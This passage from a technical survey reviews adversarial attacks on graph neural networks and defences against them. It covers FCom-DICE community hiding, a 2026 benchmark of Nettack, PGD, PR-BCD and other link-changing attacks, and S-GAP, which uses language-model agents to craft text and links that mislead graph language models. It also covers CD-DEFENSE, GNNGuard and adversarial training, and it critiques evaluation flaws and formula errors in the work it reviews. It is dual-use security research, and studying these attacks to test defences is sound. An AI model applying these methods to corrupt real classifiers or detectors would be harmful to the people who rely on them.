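(The printed algorithm selects the largest feature distance in step 2, which would give the least similar community. The text says the most similar, so an implementation should select the smallest distance.)

In a GNN, steps 3 and 4 reinforce each other. The new neighbour pulls the member's representation towards the outside community, and so do the member's new features. The member also passes these features to its old neighbours.

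Against DMoN, FCom-DICE beat DICE at every combination of mixing and feature distance. The relative gains were largest where DICE was least effective. At μ = 0.01, the average gain in M1 exceeded 2,000% for σ_c between 1 and 2, and the gain in M2 exceeded 500% for σ_c between 0.5 and 2. With almost completely overlapping features, the gains fell as low as 8.2% for M1 and 2.1% for M2, because little feature evidence was left to remove.

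Gains above 2,000% mostly reflect DICE's near-zero scores. A rise in M1 from 0.002 to 0.042 is a gain of 2,000%, yet the community remains largely intact. For the detectors DiffPool and MinCutPool, Manatova and colleagues report absolute differences instead, because scores near zero made the percentages unstable. Absolute differences would be more informative for DMoN as well.

FCom-DICE also needs a smaller link budget, and its scores level off at 20% to 30% of the number of inside links. But this budget doesn't count the feature changes, which are numerous. In the community of 40 nodes above, a 20% budget permits 90 link changes, half of them additions. Each addition overwrites the features of a random member, so about 27 of the 40 members would end up with another community's average features, or about 33 with a 30% budget. The scores may level off because few members still have their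 original features. FCom-DICE changes both the choice of links and the features, so comparing it with DICE does not show how much each change contributes. Running FCom-DICE without step 4 would separate the two effects.

The attack is easier to notice at high budgets. The degree distribution always passes Nettack's strict test at budgets up to 15%, but above that it fails for some large and well-separated communities. The budgets at which the scores level off are partly outside this range. The grouping of the whole network hardly changes even at high budgets, but a measure of the whole network would stay nearly flat even if a community of 40 nodes dissolved, because such a community is only 4% of the graph. The attacker also needs to know more than with DICE, namely the features and communities of the entire network.

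Manatova and colleagues repeated the comparison on networks of Wikipedia pages, Facebook users and Bitcoin transactions. These networks have no agreed communities, so the researchers ran Louvain 50 times and grouped nodes that often appeared together. With artificial features on the real links, FCom-DICE gained most on Wikipedia, moderately on Bitcoin and least on Facebook. It sometimes did slightly worse than DICE when those features overlapped. The gain in M1 was considerably larger with the original Facebook features. Results against DiffPool and MinCutPool were less consistent, and M2 fell on some networks. Both detectors tend to form a few huge communities, which left little to hide.

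## Results against node classification and other graph tasks

In node classification every target has a known correct label, so a tester can count errors directly. The task also has standard attacks against which any new generator can be compared. In a comparison of these attacks under equal conditions, published in May 2026, Ngo and colleagues found that the choice of graph and targets affected the results at least as much as the choice of attack.

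### How the standard attacks choose links

The standard attacks all train a surrogate and use it to choose which links to change for one target at a time. Nettack scores each permitted change on its surrogate, makes the most damaging one, and repeats until the budget runs out. GOttack (2025) searches in a similar way but first limits the candidates to nodes in promising positions within the graph's small local patterns. FGA, the fast gradient attack of Chen and colleagues, uses the surrogate's gradient to pick one pair of nodes at a time, much as GradArgmax does.

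PGD (projected gradient descent) gives every possible change a value between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the values over many gradient steps. It then uses these values as probabilities to choose at random which changes to make. PR-BCD works on a random block of possible changes at a time, so it never stores a value for every pair of nodes. SGA saves work by computing gradients only in a small subgraph around the target. Its surrogate model is a simplified GCN with no non-linear function between layers.

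These shortcuts matter more as the graph grows. The table shows how many seconds each attack took to choose one change for each of 50 targets.

| Attack | Cora (2,708 nodes) | PubMed (19,717 nodes) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 0.36 | 13.7 | 38 times |
| GOttack | 8.1 | 153.8 | 19 times |
| SGA | 16.9 | 18.1 | 1.1 times |
| Nettack | 19.7 | 423.8 | 21 times |
| PGD | 110.9 | 4,114.7 | 37 times |
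| PR-BCD | 159.2 | 173.8 | 1.1 times |

### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark took 453,461 training runs, 78% of them for tuning the models. It covers six graphs. Three are citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and PubMed), in which linked papers usually share a topic, and two are networks of Wikipedia pages (Squirrel and Chameleon), in which linked pages often have different labels. The sixth, OGB-Arxiv, is a much larger citation network.

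For all but the largest graph, Ngo and colleagues used five random splits of the nodes, with 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and ran each split three times. The undefended victims were a GCN and three GNNs that combine neighbours' features in other ways (GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA). Each run attacked 50 targets, so most of the percentages below are based on 750 attacks.

Tuning the victims instead of using fixed settings changed the misclassification rate by about 5 points on average, but not in a consistent direction, so the rate for an untuned victim can be too high or too low. With five changes under poisoning, tuning raised SGA's rate against GIN on Cora by 20.8 points and lowered Nettack's rate against GraphSAGE on PubMed by 18.5 points.

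Each attack used the same surrogate model against every victim, and that surrogate was a GCN for every optimised attack except SGA. GCN victims are therefore the easy case for most of the attacks, and tests on the other victims measure how well the attacks transfer to different models.

### One changed link

The next table shows the percentage of targets that a tuned GCN misclassified after one link change. The GCN had classified all the targets correctly before the attack. L1D-RND is a rule of thumb, explained below.

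| Attack | Cora, evasion | Cora, poisoning | PubMed, evasion | Squirrel, evasion | Chameleon, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 30.0 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 31.7 | 34.1 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 32.8 | 29.6 | 69.9 | 58.0 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 29.3 | 34.3 | 52.0 | 45.5 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 33.3 | 35.9 | 13.3 | 23.5 |
| L1D-RND | 13.2 | 15.5 | 10.9 | 24.9 | 21.9 |

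In evasion, a single change flipped between 26% and 32% of the targets on Cora. The six optimised attacks differed by less than 6 points, and each had a standard deviation of 3.5 to 5.2 points across runs, so their order on this graph means little. PR-BCD ranks first of the six on Cora and last on PubMed.

The results are clearer at larger budgets. With two to five link changes in evasion, Nettack had the highest success rate in 36 of the 48 combinations of citation network, victim and budget. PR-BCD did better mainly when the victim was a GCN like its surrogate. With two changes on Cora, PR-BCD flipped 53.9% of the GCN's targets and Nettack flipped 49.6%, but PR-BCD flipped fewer than Nettack against GraphSAGE (35.5% versus 41.9%) and PNA (43.1% versus 49.9%). Testing only on GCNs would therefore have made PR-BCD look stronger, although Nettack was the stronger attack for an attacker who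 doesn't know the victim.

GraphSAGE was the hardest model to attack on the citation networks. Nettack's average rate against it in evasion attacks was 44.8% across all three networks and five budgets, compared with 48.5% against GIN, the next hardest. GraphSAGE handles a node's own representation separately from the summary of its neighbours, which may limit how much a false neighbour can obscure the node's own features, though the benchmark does not test this explanation.

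Retraining on the changed graph usually helps the attacker. Averaged over the citation networks and the four victim models, Nettack's success rate with one change was 27.76% in evasion and 32.48% in poisoning. This is a rise of 4.72 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms, although Ngo and colleagues call it a 4.72% relative increase. All of the rise comes from Cora and Citeseer; on PubMed the rate fell from 31.0% to 30.1%. The benchmark has no comparison with models retrained on the clean graph, so some of the rise may come from retraining alone.

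### Graphs whose linked nodes differ

Nettack was the best attack on the citation networks, but on the Squirrel and Chameleon graphs it was last or nearly last against every undefended victim. FGA moved up from second place to first on these two graphs.

Nettack seems to have failed on these graphs, rather than just performed slightly worse than other attacks. Its success rate against the GCN on Squirrel stayed between 1.3% and 2.1% as the budget rose from one change to five, while GOttack, which uses a similar search, stayed between 10.9% and 14.0%. The surrogate's architecture is unlikely to be the main cause, because FGA also relies on a GCN surrogate and changed the predictions for most of its targets. The cause may be the search itself or the code, and the benchmark does not distinguish between them. Until someone does, Nettack's low success rates on these graphs are poor evidence that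 a victim model is robust.

The effect of the budget also differs between the two kinds of graph. One change flipped 34.0% of targets on the Wikipedia networks and 27.8% on the citation networks, averaged over all seven attacks and the undefended victims. With five changes, the order reversed, with 46.9% flipped on the Wikipedia networks and 52.2% on the citation networks. Results reported for only one budget could therefore make either kind of graph look more fragile.

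### What can run on a larger graph

Most of the attacks could not complete the tests on OGB-Arxiv, which has 169,343 nodes and is small by industrial standards. Only SGA, PR-BCD and L1D-RND finished within the 120-hour limit, and only against GCN and GraphSAGE. FGA and PGD need the full adjacency matrix, which has 28.7 billion entries and takes more than 100 GiB of memory. Nettack fits in memory but took about 21 minutes, including surrogate training, to attack one target with one change, compared with about 4 seconds for SGA.

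| Attack, evasion | GCN, one change | GCN, five changes | GraphSAGE, one change | GraphSAGE, five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 36.7% | 58.7% | 40.7% | 71.3% |
| PR-BCD | 23.3% | 39.3% | 20.7% | 28.0% |
| L1D-RND | 16.0% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 34.7% |

SGA led by at least 13 points at every budget, in both evasion and poisoning. These figures come from three runs on a single split, so each rests on 150 attacks. SGA's lead is large enough to be reliable despite this limited testing, but the gap between PR-BCD and L1D-RND against the GCN with five changes is too small to be.

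GraphSAGE was the hardest model to attack on the citation networks above, but here SGA changed the predicted class of more target nodes for GraphSAGE than for the GCN. GraphSAGE's apparent robustness therefore does not hold for every graph and attack.

### A rule of thumb that sometimes wins

L1D-RND uses no surrogate, gradients or labels. For each change it tosses a coin:

1. To add a link, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not linked to the target and picks the one with the most links.
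2. To delete a link, it draws a random sample of the target's original neighbours. It picks the one with the highest influence score, which adds up the absolute feature values of that neighbour and of all the nodes linked to it.

This attack took 0.17 seconds for 50 targets on Cora. On the citation networks it was usually the weakest of the seven attacks, and extra changes helped it less than they helped the others. With five changes on Cora, it flipped the GCN's predictions for 32.1% of targets, while every optimised attack flipped at least 59%.

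L1D-RND, however, had the highest one-change evasion rate against PNA on all three citation networks. On Citeseer it flipped 39.3% of targets, compared with 32.8% for Nettack, the best optimised attack. On Chameleon it was the most effective attack in 7 of the 15 evasion comparisons with undefended victims. On OGB-Arxiv it beat PR-BCD in 8 of 10 comparisons against GraphSAGE, and it also did well against several defended models.

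The GCN's layer rule may explain why results vary so much by victim model. If a target has four links after the attack, a new neighbour that also has four gets a weight of 0.2, while a hub with 99 links gets only 0.045. Linking a target to a hub is therefore a weak attack on a standard GCN. PNA combines several ways of summarising neighbours, some of which may give the hub more influence.

Ngo and colleagues also tested a version that only adds links. It often did better than the full rule, so choosing at random whether to add or delete a link may waste part of the budget on deletions. The additions-only version is arguably the fairer baseline for a new generator.

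### Well-connected targets

On the citation networks, the benchmark's clearest pattern is that attacks succeed less often against nodes with more links. On Cora, averaged over Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD and the four undefended victims, the evasion rate was 88% for targets with one link, 61% for those with five and 18% for those with fifteen. On Citeseer it was 84%, 47% and 1%. The decline is not smooth (on Cora the rate is 29% at nine links and 47% at twelve), and the rates for higher degrees vary widely. For the ten highest-degree targets, average rates under poisoning ranged from 5% to 28%, although none of the victims had a defence. Attacks that change features also succeeded less often on high-degree nodes (about 12% on average) than on low-degree ones (about 95%).

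Most earlier studies missed this because of how their targets were chosen. The usual selection, from the Nettack paper, consists of the ten correctly classified nodes with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and twenty chosen at random. This set contains very few hubs. Ngo and colleagues repeated their tests with it and found that the misclassification rate was on average 9.8 points lower with their own selection. They conclude that the usual selection makes attacks look stronger and GNNs more fragile than they are.

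The drop was about 7 points on Cora, 7.5 on Citeseer and 15 on PubMed. The choice of targets alone can't easily explain the PubMed drop. With one change, Nettack flipped 33.7% of the GCN's targets under the new selection and 57.7% under the usual one. If nothing else differed, Nettack must have flipped at least 62% of the random targets and at most 38% of the lowest-degree ones, even though low-degree nodes are supposed to be the easiest to flip. The two tests may have differed in some other way, so it is safer to rely on the smaller drops on Cora and Citeseer.

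Whether fragility is overstated also depends on which nodes are measured. A typical node in Cora has about four links, and random targets represent such nodes well. The benchmark draws a fifth of its targets from the highest-degree nodes, far more than their share of the graph, so its average may understate the risk to a typical node. The criticism of the usual way of selecting targets is stronger for social and payment networks, where degrees are often much higher.

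The lesson that hubs are safe has two further limits. First, the benchmark allows at most five changes per target, which is enough to replace all the connections of a node with one link but few of those of a node with 100. Under a cap of half a node's degree, like the one Gosch and colleagues use, an attacker could make seven changes at a node with fifteen links and none at a node with one. Second, the comparison by degree covers only citation networks, and a high degree protects a node only if its neighbours mostly point to the right label. On Squirrel, where pages average dozens of links, PR-BCD still flipped 70% of the GCN's targets with a single change.

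### Link prediction and graph classification

The benchmark covers only node classification. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) argues that robustness results for this task carry over to others because they all depend on message passing. This reasonably explains how a false link enters the representations, but it leaves out how the model then uses them, which differs from task to task.

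A link predictor compares two nodes, so an attacker can change the links around either one. Lin, Ji and Li (2020), in an early study of GNN-based link prediction, attacked SEAL, which judges a possible link from the subgraph around its two end nodes. They chose the changes with a greedy search and lowered SEAL's performance substantially. The same changes worked against several older link-prediction rules that use no neural network. As with the edit mask's transfer to Louvain and Leiden, this suggests that the attack removed real evidence from the graph rather than exploiting a quirk of one model.

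A graph classifier condenses all the nodes into one summary, which dilutes the effect of any one change but lets the attacker make it anywhere in the graph. The graphs are often tiny. In the Mutagenicity collection, which Tang and colleagues attacked, one link is about 3% of the links in the average graph. Each link is also a chemical bond, so changing one produces a different molecule, which may really belong to the other class. Success rates on such data are hard to interpret unless a chemist checks the changed graphs.

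### GNNs with language-model features

In Cora, each paper's features are zeros and ones that mark which words from a fixed list the paper contains. A newer design replaces these with numbers that a language model computes from the full text, then trains an ordinary GNN on them. This gives an attacker another target besides the links, because editing the text can change the features.

Ma and colleagues combined eight ways of computing features from text with three GNNs, giving 24 victim models. The GNNs are GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, the last of which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Some of the feature methods take numbers directly from a large or small language model, while others first have a large model write an explanation of the text.

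All the attacks in the test were poisoning attacks. Six changed links, some targeting single nodes and others overall accuracy. Three more altered the text by character, word or sentence. For these, the researchers changed the texts to mislead a language model, then trained the GNN on the resulting features. They did not change the language models.

Three of the four datasets (Cora, PubMed and a network of products) are old enough that a language model's training data may have included them and their labels. The fourth, Tape-arxiv23, came out after many of the language models, so its labels are less likely to have been in a model's training data.

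The victim models with language-model features stayed more accurate under attack than a baseline with simpler text features, and they lost a smaller share of their accuracy. The gap was widest under heavy attack. Ma and colleagues found no consistent sign that leaked labels caused the advantage. They attribute it to features that carry more information about a node's label and surroundings. This agrees with Gosch and colleagues' results on artificial graphs, where false links rarely changed the most likely class once the features almost identified it. Attacking links and text together did more damage than attacking either alone.

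Their main measure, the relative drop in accuracy, favours models that start out better. A model that falls from 90% to 70% loses 22% of its accuracy, and one that falls from 80% to 60% loses 25%, although both make 20 more errors per 100 nodes. The difference between models' accuracy after the attack is easier to interpret.

The attacker in these tests knows the graph, the texts and some of the labels, but not the victim model. The attacks therefore have to be computed on another model and transferred to the victim, so some of the measured robustness may come from attacks failing to transfer. An attack that computes its changes on the same language-model features the victim uses would be a harder test.

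### Graph language models

Graph language models use a large language model to reason over the texts and links together. In *S-GAP*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attack three such models. They argue that earlier attacks plan the false text and the false links separately, so the two don't fit together, and a language model that detects the mismatch can ignore both.

S-GAP is an evasion attack whose planner settles on a shared idea before choosing text or links. The idea has two parts: the aspects of the target's topic to preserve, and a conflicting topic to introduce. The attack then runs in a loop:

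1. One language-model agent proposes the idea.
2. Another agent turns it into several concrete changes. It takes the ends of new links from a pool of nodes whose texts are least similar to the target's.
3. A surrogate GNN scores each change by how much it lowers confidence in the target's original class.
4. A coordinating agent describes the outcome in words and either asks for a revised idea or stops.

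The attacker can see the clean graph and the training labels but cannot query the victim model. In one setting, the attacker adds new nodes with their own texts and links. A new paper that spans two topics can plausibly cite papers on both, which makes links between unlike papers look natural. In the other setting, the attacker rewrites the target's text and changes its links.

Across four datasets, three victim models and both settings, S-GAP improved on the success rate of the strongest rival attacks by 7.02% on average. The surrogate is a plain GNN, so at least some of the weakness carries over between very different kinds of model. The evidence for stealth is weaker, and human readers might judge the links differently from the language model that rated how plausible they were. On Cora, that model's ratings for the attacked graph were much closer to those for the original graph than with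 earlier attacks.

Rewriting a paper's text can again make its correct label uncertain. If the new text introduces another topic, the paper may now partly belong to that topic, so a model that changes its label has not clearly made a mistake. Adding nodes avoids this problem for the text, because the target paper's own words stay the same.

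## Testing defences

The community-detection attacks so far met detectors with no protection. Niu and colleagues also built a defence, CD-DEFENSE, which edits the changed graph before the detector runs on it. It uses a trainable edit mask like the one in their attack, but it has no record of which links the attacker changed. Instead it tries to lower the graph's Rayleigh quotient,

R = Σ Aᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² / Σ xᵢ²,

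where x gives each node one number, such as a feature, and the upper sum runs over pairs of nodes. The quotient is high when linked nodes have very different values. Niu and colleagues reason that attackers tend to link unlike nodes and separate similar ones, so lowering the quotient should undo the damage.

In the six-node graph, only the bridge joins a node with value 0 to a node with value 1, so the quotient is 1/3. Adding the link c–e raises it to 2/3. Deleting a–c leaves the quotient unchanged, because both ends have the value 0.

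After both of the attacker's changes, a defender allowed two edits gets the lowest quotient by deleting c–d and c–e. This puts c back with a and b but doesn't restore the original graph, because a–c is still missing and the defence has removed the bridge, a genuine link.

An attacker who only deletes links can exploit this. If the attacker deletes a–c and b–c, node c keeps only its link to d, and the quotient is still 1/3. The only edit that lowers the quotient is deleting c–d, so the defence deletes that link too, which completes the attack by leaving c with no links.

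Real features rarely match exactly, but the problem remains. An added link contributes (xᵢ − xⱼ)² to the quotient. This term is never negative, so no addition can lower the quotient if x is fixed. Yet Niu and colleagues show an example from the DBLP coauthor network in which CD-DEFENSE restores a link that the attacker had deleted. Their code may require some additions, or it may recompute x from the changed graph. The paper describes x only as "the signal on the social network", so a tester has to find out which explanation is correct.

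### What CD-DEFENSE recovers

Niu and colleagues ran CD-DEFENSE on the graphs that their edit mask had already produced. Each cell in the table gives M1, then M2. The table omits Cora and Photos, whose scores include the unexplained repeated entries.

| Graph | Clean | Attacked | After CD-DEFENSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 3.61%, 34.11% | 6.06%, 44.89% | 3.58%, 35.67% |
| Citeseer | 5.37%, 58.32% | 6.33%, 63.72% | 5.47%, 60.02% |
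| Flickr | 4.63%, 47.35% | 7.18%, 54.16% | 4.87%, 50.17% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 3.88%, 43.97% | 5.73%, 56.56% | 3.94%, 47.06% |

The defence removes at least 90% of the rise in M1 on these graphs and between 59% and 86% of the rise in M2. On DBLP it does better than five other defences, the best of which leaves M1 at 4.05%.

M1 and M2 measure only how the targets are spread, so two quite different groupings can have the same scores. Niu and colleagues define a good defence as one that keeps the grouping close to the original, but these scores don't show whether the detector found the original communities again.

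There are also signs that the defence makes communities more distinct in general instead of reversing the attack. With Louvain, M1 is 4.02% on the clean DBLP graph and 3.88% on the defended one. With Leiden, it falls from 4.21% to 3.65%. M2 is also slightly below its clean value with both detectors, so the targets are easier to find than before the attack. Deleting links between dissimilar nodes would have this effect on almost any graph. Running CD-DEFENSE on the clean graph would show how much of the recovery is unrelated to the attack.

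This control is more important because every change the attacker made under the one-step limit of the main tests may have been a deletion. Deletions can only lower the quotient or leave it unchanged, and the defender counts a lower quotient as an improvement to the graph.

### An attacker who anticipates the defence

In these tests the attacker chose links without considering the defence. In CD-GAME, also by Niu and colleagues, the attacker moves first and assumes that the defender will respond with the edits that minimise the quotient. Economists call this leader-follower setup a Stackelberg game.

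When the attacker accounts for CD-DEFENSE, M1 on DBLP after the defence is 4.54% instead of 3.58%, and M2 is 41.02% instead of 35.67%. The attacker keeps 38% of the original rise in M1 and 64% of the rise in M2. On the other three graphs in the table, the attacker keeps between 44% and 59% of the rise in M1 and between 64% and 78% of the rise in M2. Much of CD-DEFENSE's success therefore depended on the attacker ignoring it.

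Niu and colleagues illustrate the change in tactics with 12 authors from DBLP, one of whom, Yoshua Bengio, is the target. The plain attack deletes one link to a very similar author, and the defence restores it. In the game, the attacker evades the defence by making two changes instead of one. It deletes one link and adds another, both involving less similar authors, and the defender's edit reverses neither.

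### What the equilibrium theorem proves

Niu and colleagues prove that CD-GAME has an equilibrium. The proof is short because each side has only finitely many sets of links to choose from. For each attack, at least one reply minimises the defender's loss. Given those replies, at least one attack is best for the attacker.

The same argument works for any game of this kind with finitely many choices, but it doesn't show that the training procedure finds the equilibrium. The procedure adjusts continuous priorities in fixed steps and then rounds them, so it could instead cycle or settle on a poor choice. A tester can check whether it finds the equilibrium on a tiny graph by trying every combination of changes. Six nodes form 15 pairs, so if each side may change at most one link, there are only 256 combinations.

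The paper also calls the result a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better while the other's choice stays fixed. This is a stronger condition than being the outcome of a leader–follower game. Suppose an attacker can delete link P or link Q, and the defender can then restore the missing link. If the attacker deletes P, the defender restores P. With the defender's choice fixed at P, the attacker would do better by deleting Q, so the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium.

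### The attacker's derivative

To plan ahead, the attacker needs to know how a small change in the attack mask Mₐ alters the attack loss Lₐ, including its effect through the defender's reply M_d. The chain rule gives

dLₐ/dMₐ = ∂Lₐ/∂Mₐ + (dM_d/dMₐ)ᵀ ∂Lₐ/∂M_d.

At the defender's best reply, the slope ∂L_d/∂M_d is zero. It has to stay zero as the attack changes, so

∂²L_d/∂M_d∂Mₐ + (∂²L_d/∂M_d²)(dM_d/dMₐ) = 0.

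Solving this for dM_d/dMₐ and substituting it above gives

dLₐ/dMₐ = ∂Lₐ/∂Mₐ − (∂²L_d/∂M_d∂Mₐ)ᵀ (∂²L_d/∂M_d²)⁻¹ ∂Lₐ/∂M_d.

The formula in the paper ends with ∂Lₐ/∂Mₐ instead of ∂Lₐ/∂M_d, so it leaves out how the defender's reply affects the attacker. This may be a misprint, but it is serious if the code contains the same error.

A simple game in which the attacker chooses a number a and the defender chooses a number d shows the consequence. The defender's loss is ½(d − a)² and the attacker's is 2d − a. The defender always responds with d = a, so the attacker's loss becomes a, and the attacker should lower a. The correct derivative, +1, leads the attacker to do this. The printed formula gives −2, and because CD-GAME uses only the sign of the derivative, the attacker would raise a instead.

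Correcting the formula would still leave a second problem. If x is fixed, the Rayleigh quotient is linear in the link strengths, so its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the defender's mask is all zeros and has no inverse. The assumption that the slope is zero at the minimum also fails, because a linear function reaches its minimum at the end of the permitted range.

An implementation can avoid this by adding a small number to the diagonal of the matrix or by letting x depend on the graph. If it instead uses a pseudo-inverse, which is zero for a zero matrix, the correction is zero too, and the attacker responds to the defender's latest edits without anticipating the next ones. The 4.54% may still be a correct measurement of a better attack, but that attack isn't necessarily the best possible.

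### Defended models in the 2026 benchmark

In node classification, the defence is often part of the network. GNNGuard compares the features of linked nodes in each layer and reduces or removes the influence of links between dissimilar ones. In the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard was the strongest defence on the citation networks. With one changed link, the seven attacks against it flipped an average of 5.01% of targets in evasion and 5.92% in poisoning. On Cora, the evasion rates ranged from 6.3% to 8.4%, while the best attack on an undefended GCN flipped 32.1% of targets.

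The protection was weaker on average across the defended models. Nettack's success rate fell from 49.1% to 32.2% in evasion attacks and from 53.6% to 23.6% in poisoning attacks.

GNNGuard's most impressive result, on the Wikipedia page network Chameleon, is also its least informative. No attack flipped a target there because GNNGuard had deleted every link in the graph, leaving a classifier that used only node features and that link changes could not affect. The attack success rate also covers only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it does not show how many correct predictions the model lost by ignoring the links. A robustness score should therefore be reported with the model's clean accuracy and the share of links the defence keeps.

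RUNG, another defended network, did best overall on the two Wikipedia graphs. Changing one link flipped at most 2.7% of targets in evasion, but up to 20.5% on Squirrel and 16.4% on Chameleon in poisoning. As with the undefended models, some of this difference may come from retraining alone.

L1D-RND, the rule of thumb that uses no surrogate, had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 comparisons with defended models in evasion and 18 of 45 in poisoning. This is probably because most of the other attacks had chosen their links to fool an undefended GCN rather than the defended models, though L1D-RND could also be a surprisingly good attack.

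### Why a fixed attack proves little

Many defences start from a pattern in one known attack. If Nettack usually links nodes with dissimilar features, a filter that removes such links will stop it. But an attacker who knows about the filter can instead link nodes that have similar features and different labels. The attacker can also delete genuine links, which the filter cannot restore.

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) classified 49 published defences and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack. Before running any experiments, they chose seven defences to test against such attacks, covering the main types and including GNNGuard. Their attackers knew the model, its weights, the data and the defence.

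All seven defences lost much of the robustness their original papers reported, and most were little or no better than an undefended GCN. The worst case was SVD-GCN, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only its main patterns. In two settings on Cora-ML, adaptive attacks reduced its accuracy to 24% and 9%.

Such attacks take work to build against SVD-GCN, for example, because it simplifies the graph. The simplification makes gradients unstable and filters out most changed links, so an ordinary attack wastes its budget. During the attack, Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the simplification with an approximation that weights each possible link by how well it fits the graph's main patterns, so the attack could favour links that would survive the simplification. They used the original defence for the final test.

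Their general procedure is a useful guide for testing any new defence:

1. Work out which part of the model provides the protection.
2. Try cheap attacks first, including links that worked against a related model and a search that needs no gradients.
3. Attack the defended model with gradients. For poisoning, compute the gradients through the training process.
4. If the gradients vanish or become unstable, replace or switch off the component responsible while searching for links.
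5. Choose an attack loss that doesn't spend the budget on nodes the model already gets wrong.
6. Tune the attack's settings as carefully as the defence's.

Link changes chosen against ProGNN, which learns a cleaned-up graph during training, worked only when the attacked model started from the same random weights as the model used to choose them. Choosing the changes against several models with different starting weights solved this problem.

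Ngo and colleagues ran one attack, PR-BCD, directly against the defended models and found only small differences from the version that used a surrogate. They exclude attacks designed for a particular defence from the benchmark, arguing that in practice neither side knows the other's method. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that attacks without full knowledge are relevant to security. GNNGuard's 5% is therefore a fair estimate of its performance against these seven attacks, but it is poor evidence of how GNNGuard would perform against an attacker who knows how it works, because the hard filter in such models can hide useful gradients from a standard attack.

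Testing has improved since then, though unevenly. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) tests a graph-cleaning method against a grey-box attacker and a white-box attacker who knows every detail of the defence. *RGDM* (2026) adds synthetic graph structure before training and is tested against an attacker who changes links after the structure is added. The attacker may change up to 25% of the number of links in the original graph. On Citeseer, adding RGDM to a model called SG-GSR still improved SG-GSR's result by 3.9%.

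The RGDM test covers only one of two attack settings. An attacker who acts after the synthetic graph is complete bypasses the step that generates it. Someone who can change only the original graph faces a different problem, because they would have to find links whose effect survives that step. The paper says its gains do not guarantee robustness against arbitrary white-box attacks.

### Training on attacked graphs

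In each round of adversarial training, an attack changes the training graph to increase the current network's errors as much as possible. Training then updates the network's weights to reduce its errors on that changed graph.

Gosch and colleagues found a flaw in how earlier work tested defences. The test nodes are usually already in the training graph, so a model could store the clean graph and use it instead of the attacker's version. Such a model would be perfectly robust to evasion attacks without learning anything about false links. In their experiments, most of the gains reported in earlier work came from training on predicted labels for the test nodes, which leaked information about the clean graph. Because of this leak, one network's accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attack.

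They therefore left the test nodes out of training and added them afterwards. They also used a more flexible network, GPRGNN, which first processes each node's features and then learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance. A GCN's averaging rule is fixed, so training has less scope to change how the network uses links.

The attacks had a total budget for link changes and a cap on changes at each node of half its degree. Each table cell gives accuracy on the clean graph, followed by accuracy after an adaptive attack with a 25% budget.

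| Graph | GCN | GPRGNN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.0%, 45.3% | 74.2%, 50.8% | 73.7%, 70.1% |
| Cora-ML | 82.5%, 48.5% | 83.5%, 57.0% | 83.3%, 74.4% |
| PubMed | 77.4%, 52.8% | 78.8%, 54.0% | 80.5%, 74.7% |
| WikiCS | 74.6%, 35.4% | 72.8%, 49.7% | 73.3%, 62.8% |
| Squirrel | 42.0%, 15.8% | 40.0%, 28.4% | 37.8%, 33.8% |

Adversarial training helps on every graph, and it clearly lowers clean accuracy only on Squirrel. How much it helps also depends on the network. On Citeseer, it raised a GCN's accuracy under this attack to only 56.2%.

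The link changes permitted during training affect what the network learns. Without caps on the changes per node, GPRGNN learned to nearly ignore the links on a small social network, much as GNNGuard did on Chameleon, but it kept using the links when the changes were capped. Caps also limit what the training protects against. Under an uncapped attack on Citeseer, the network trained with caps scored 60.9%, while one trained without them scored 64.3%.

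These tests are stronger than most because the attacker optimises against the defended network itself. But the training and test attacks belong to the same family, so it would be useful to add an attack that chooses links by a different method. A comparison with a network that uses only node features would also help. If that network also scored about 70% on Citeseer, the adversarially trained model would have gained little from the attacked graph.

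### Training with a learned generator

A trained generator can replace gradient search as the source of changed graphs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use one in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*. It scores existing links and deletes a fixed percentage of them, starting with the highest scores. The generator learns to raise the classifier's loss while the classifier learns to lower it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also train generators to disturb features, weights and the network's internal representations.

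On clean graphs, random noise did about as well as the trained generator. Across 21 combinations of network and dataset, Yang and colleagues' preferred method, which changes the internal representations, was most accurate with random noise in 11 cases and with the generator in 10. This doesn't rule out an advantage for the generator under attack. Yang and colleagues also tested against PGD and Metattack, a standard poisoning attack, each with a 5% budget. To measure what the generator adds, one could train one classifier with it and another with random deletions, then attack each one adaptively.

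*AdvSynGNN* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator that can add links as well as delete them. The generator gives each candidate pair of nodes a probability p of being flipped. Existing links get strength 1 − p and absent links get strength p, so gradients can pass through the changed graph. A second network penalises graphs that look unrealistic overall.

Fu and colleagues test robustness by deleting 5% of the links in a protein network at random and adding another 5%. The model's score falls by 2.05%, compared with 7.95% for a GCN. Removing the generator and its companion network made the model less stable in a similar test, so these components seem to help with noise. But an attacker would choose links to do damage, and Fu and colleagues don't report a test of that kind.

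A simple rule can also produce useful training examples when it reflects what attackers can do. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) studies detectors that treat computers as nodes and the traffic between them as links. An intruder who controls one computer can easily create harmless-looking traffic, which the researchers imitate by copying harmless connections and giving the copies new end points that have very few links.

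Adversarial training improved detection under attack by as much as 90 percentage points. Galli and colleagues warn that such training generally works only against attacks that resemble its examples. An improvement this large suggests that the test attacks closely resembled the training examples, so it may not carry over to an intruder who uses another method.

### Guarantees from random noise

A tester can use an attack to show that a model is fragile, but if the attack fails, the tester still needs a proof that covers every permitted change to show that the model is robust.

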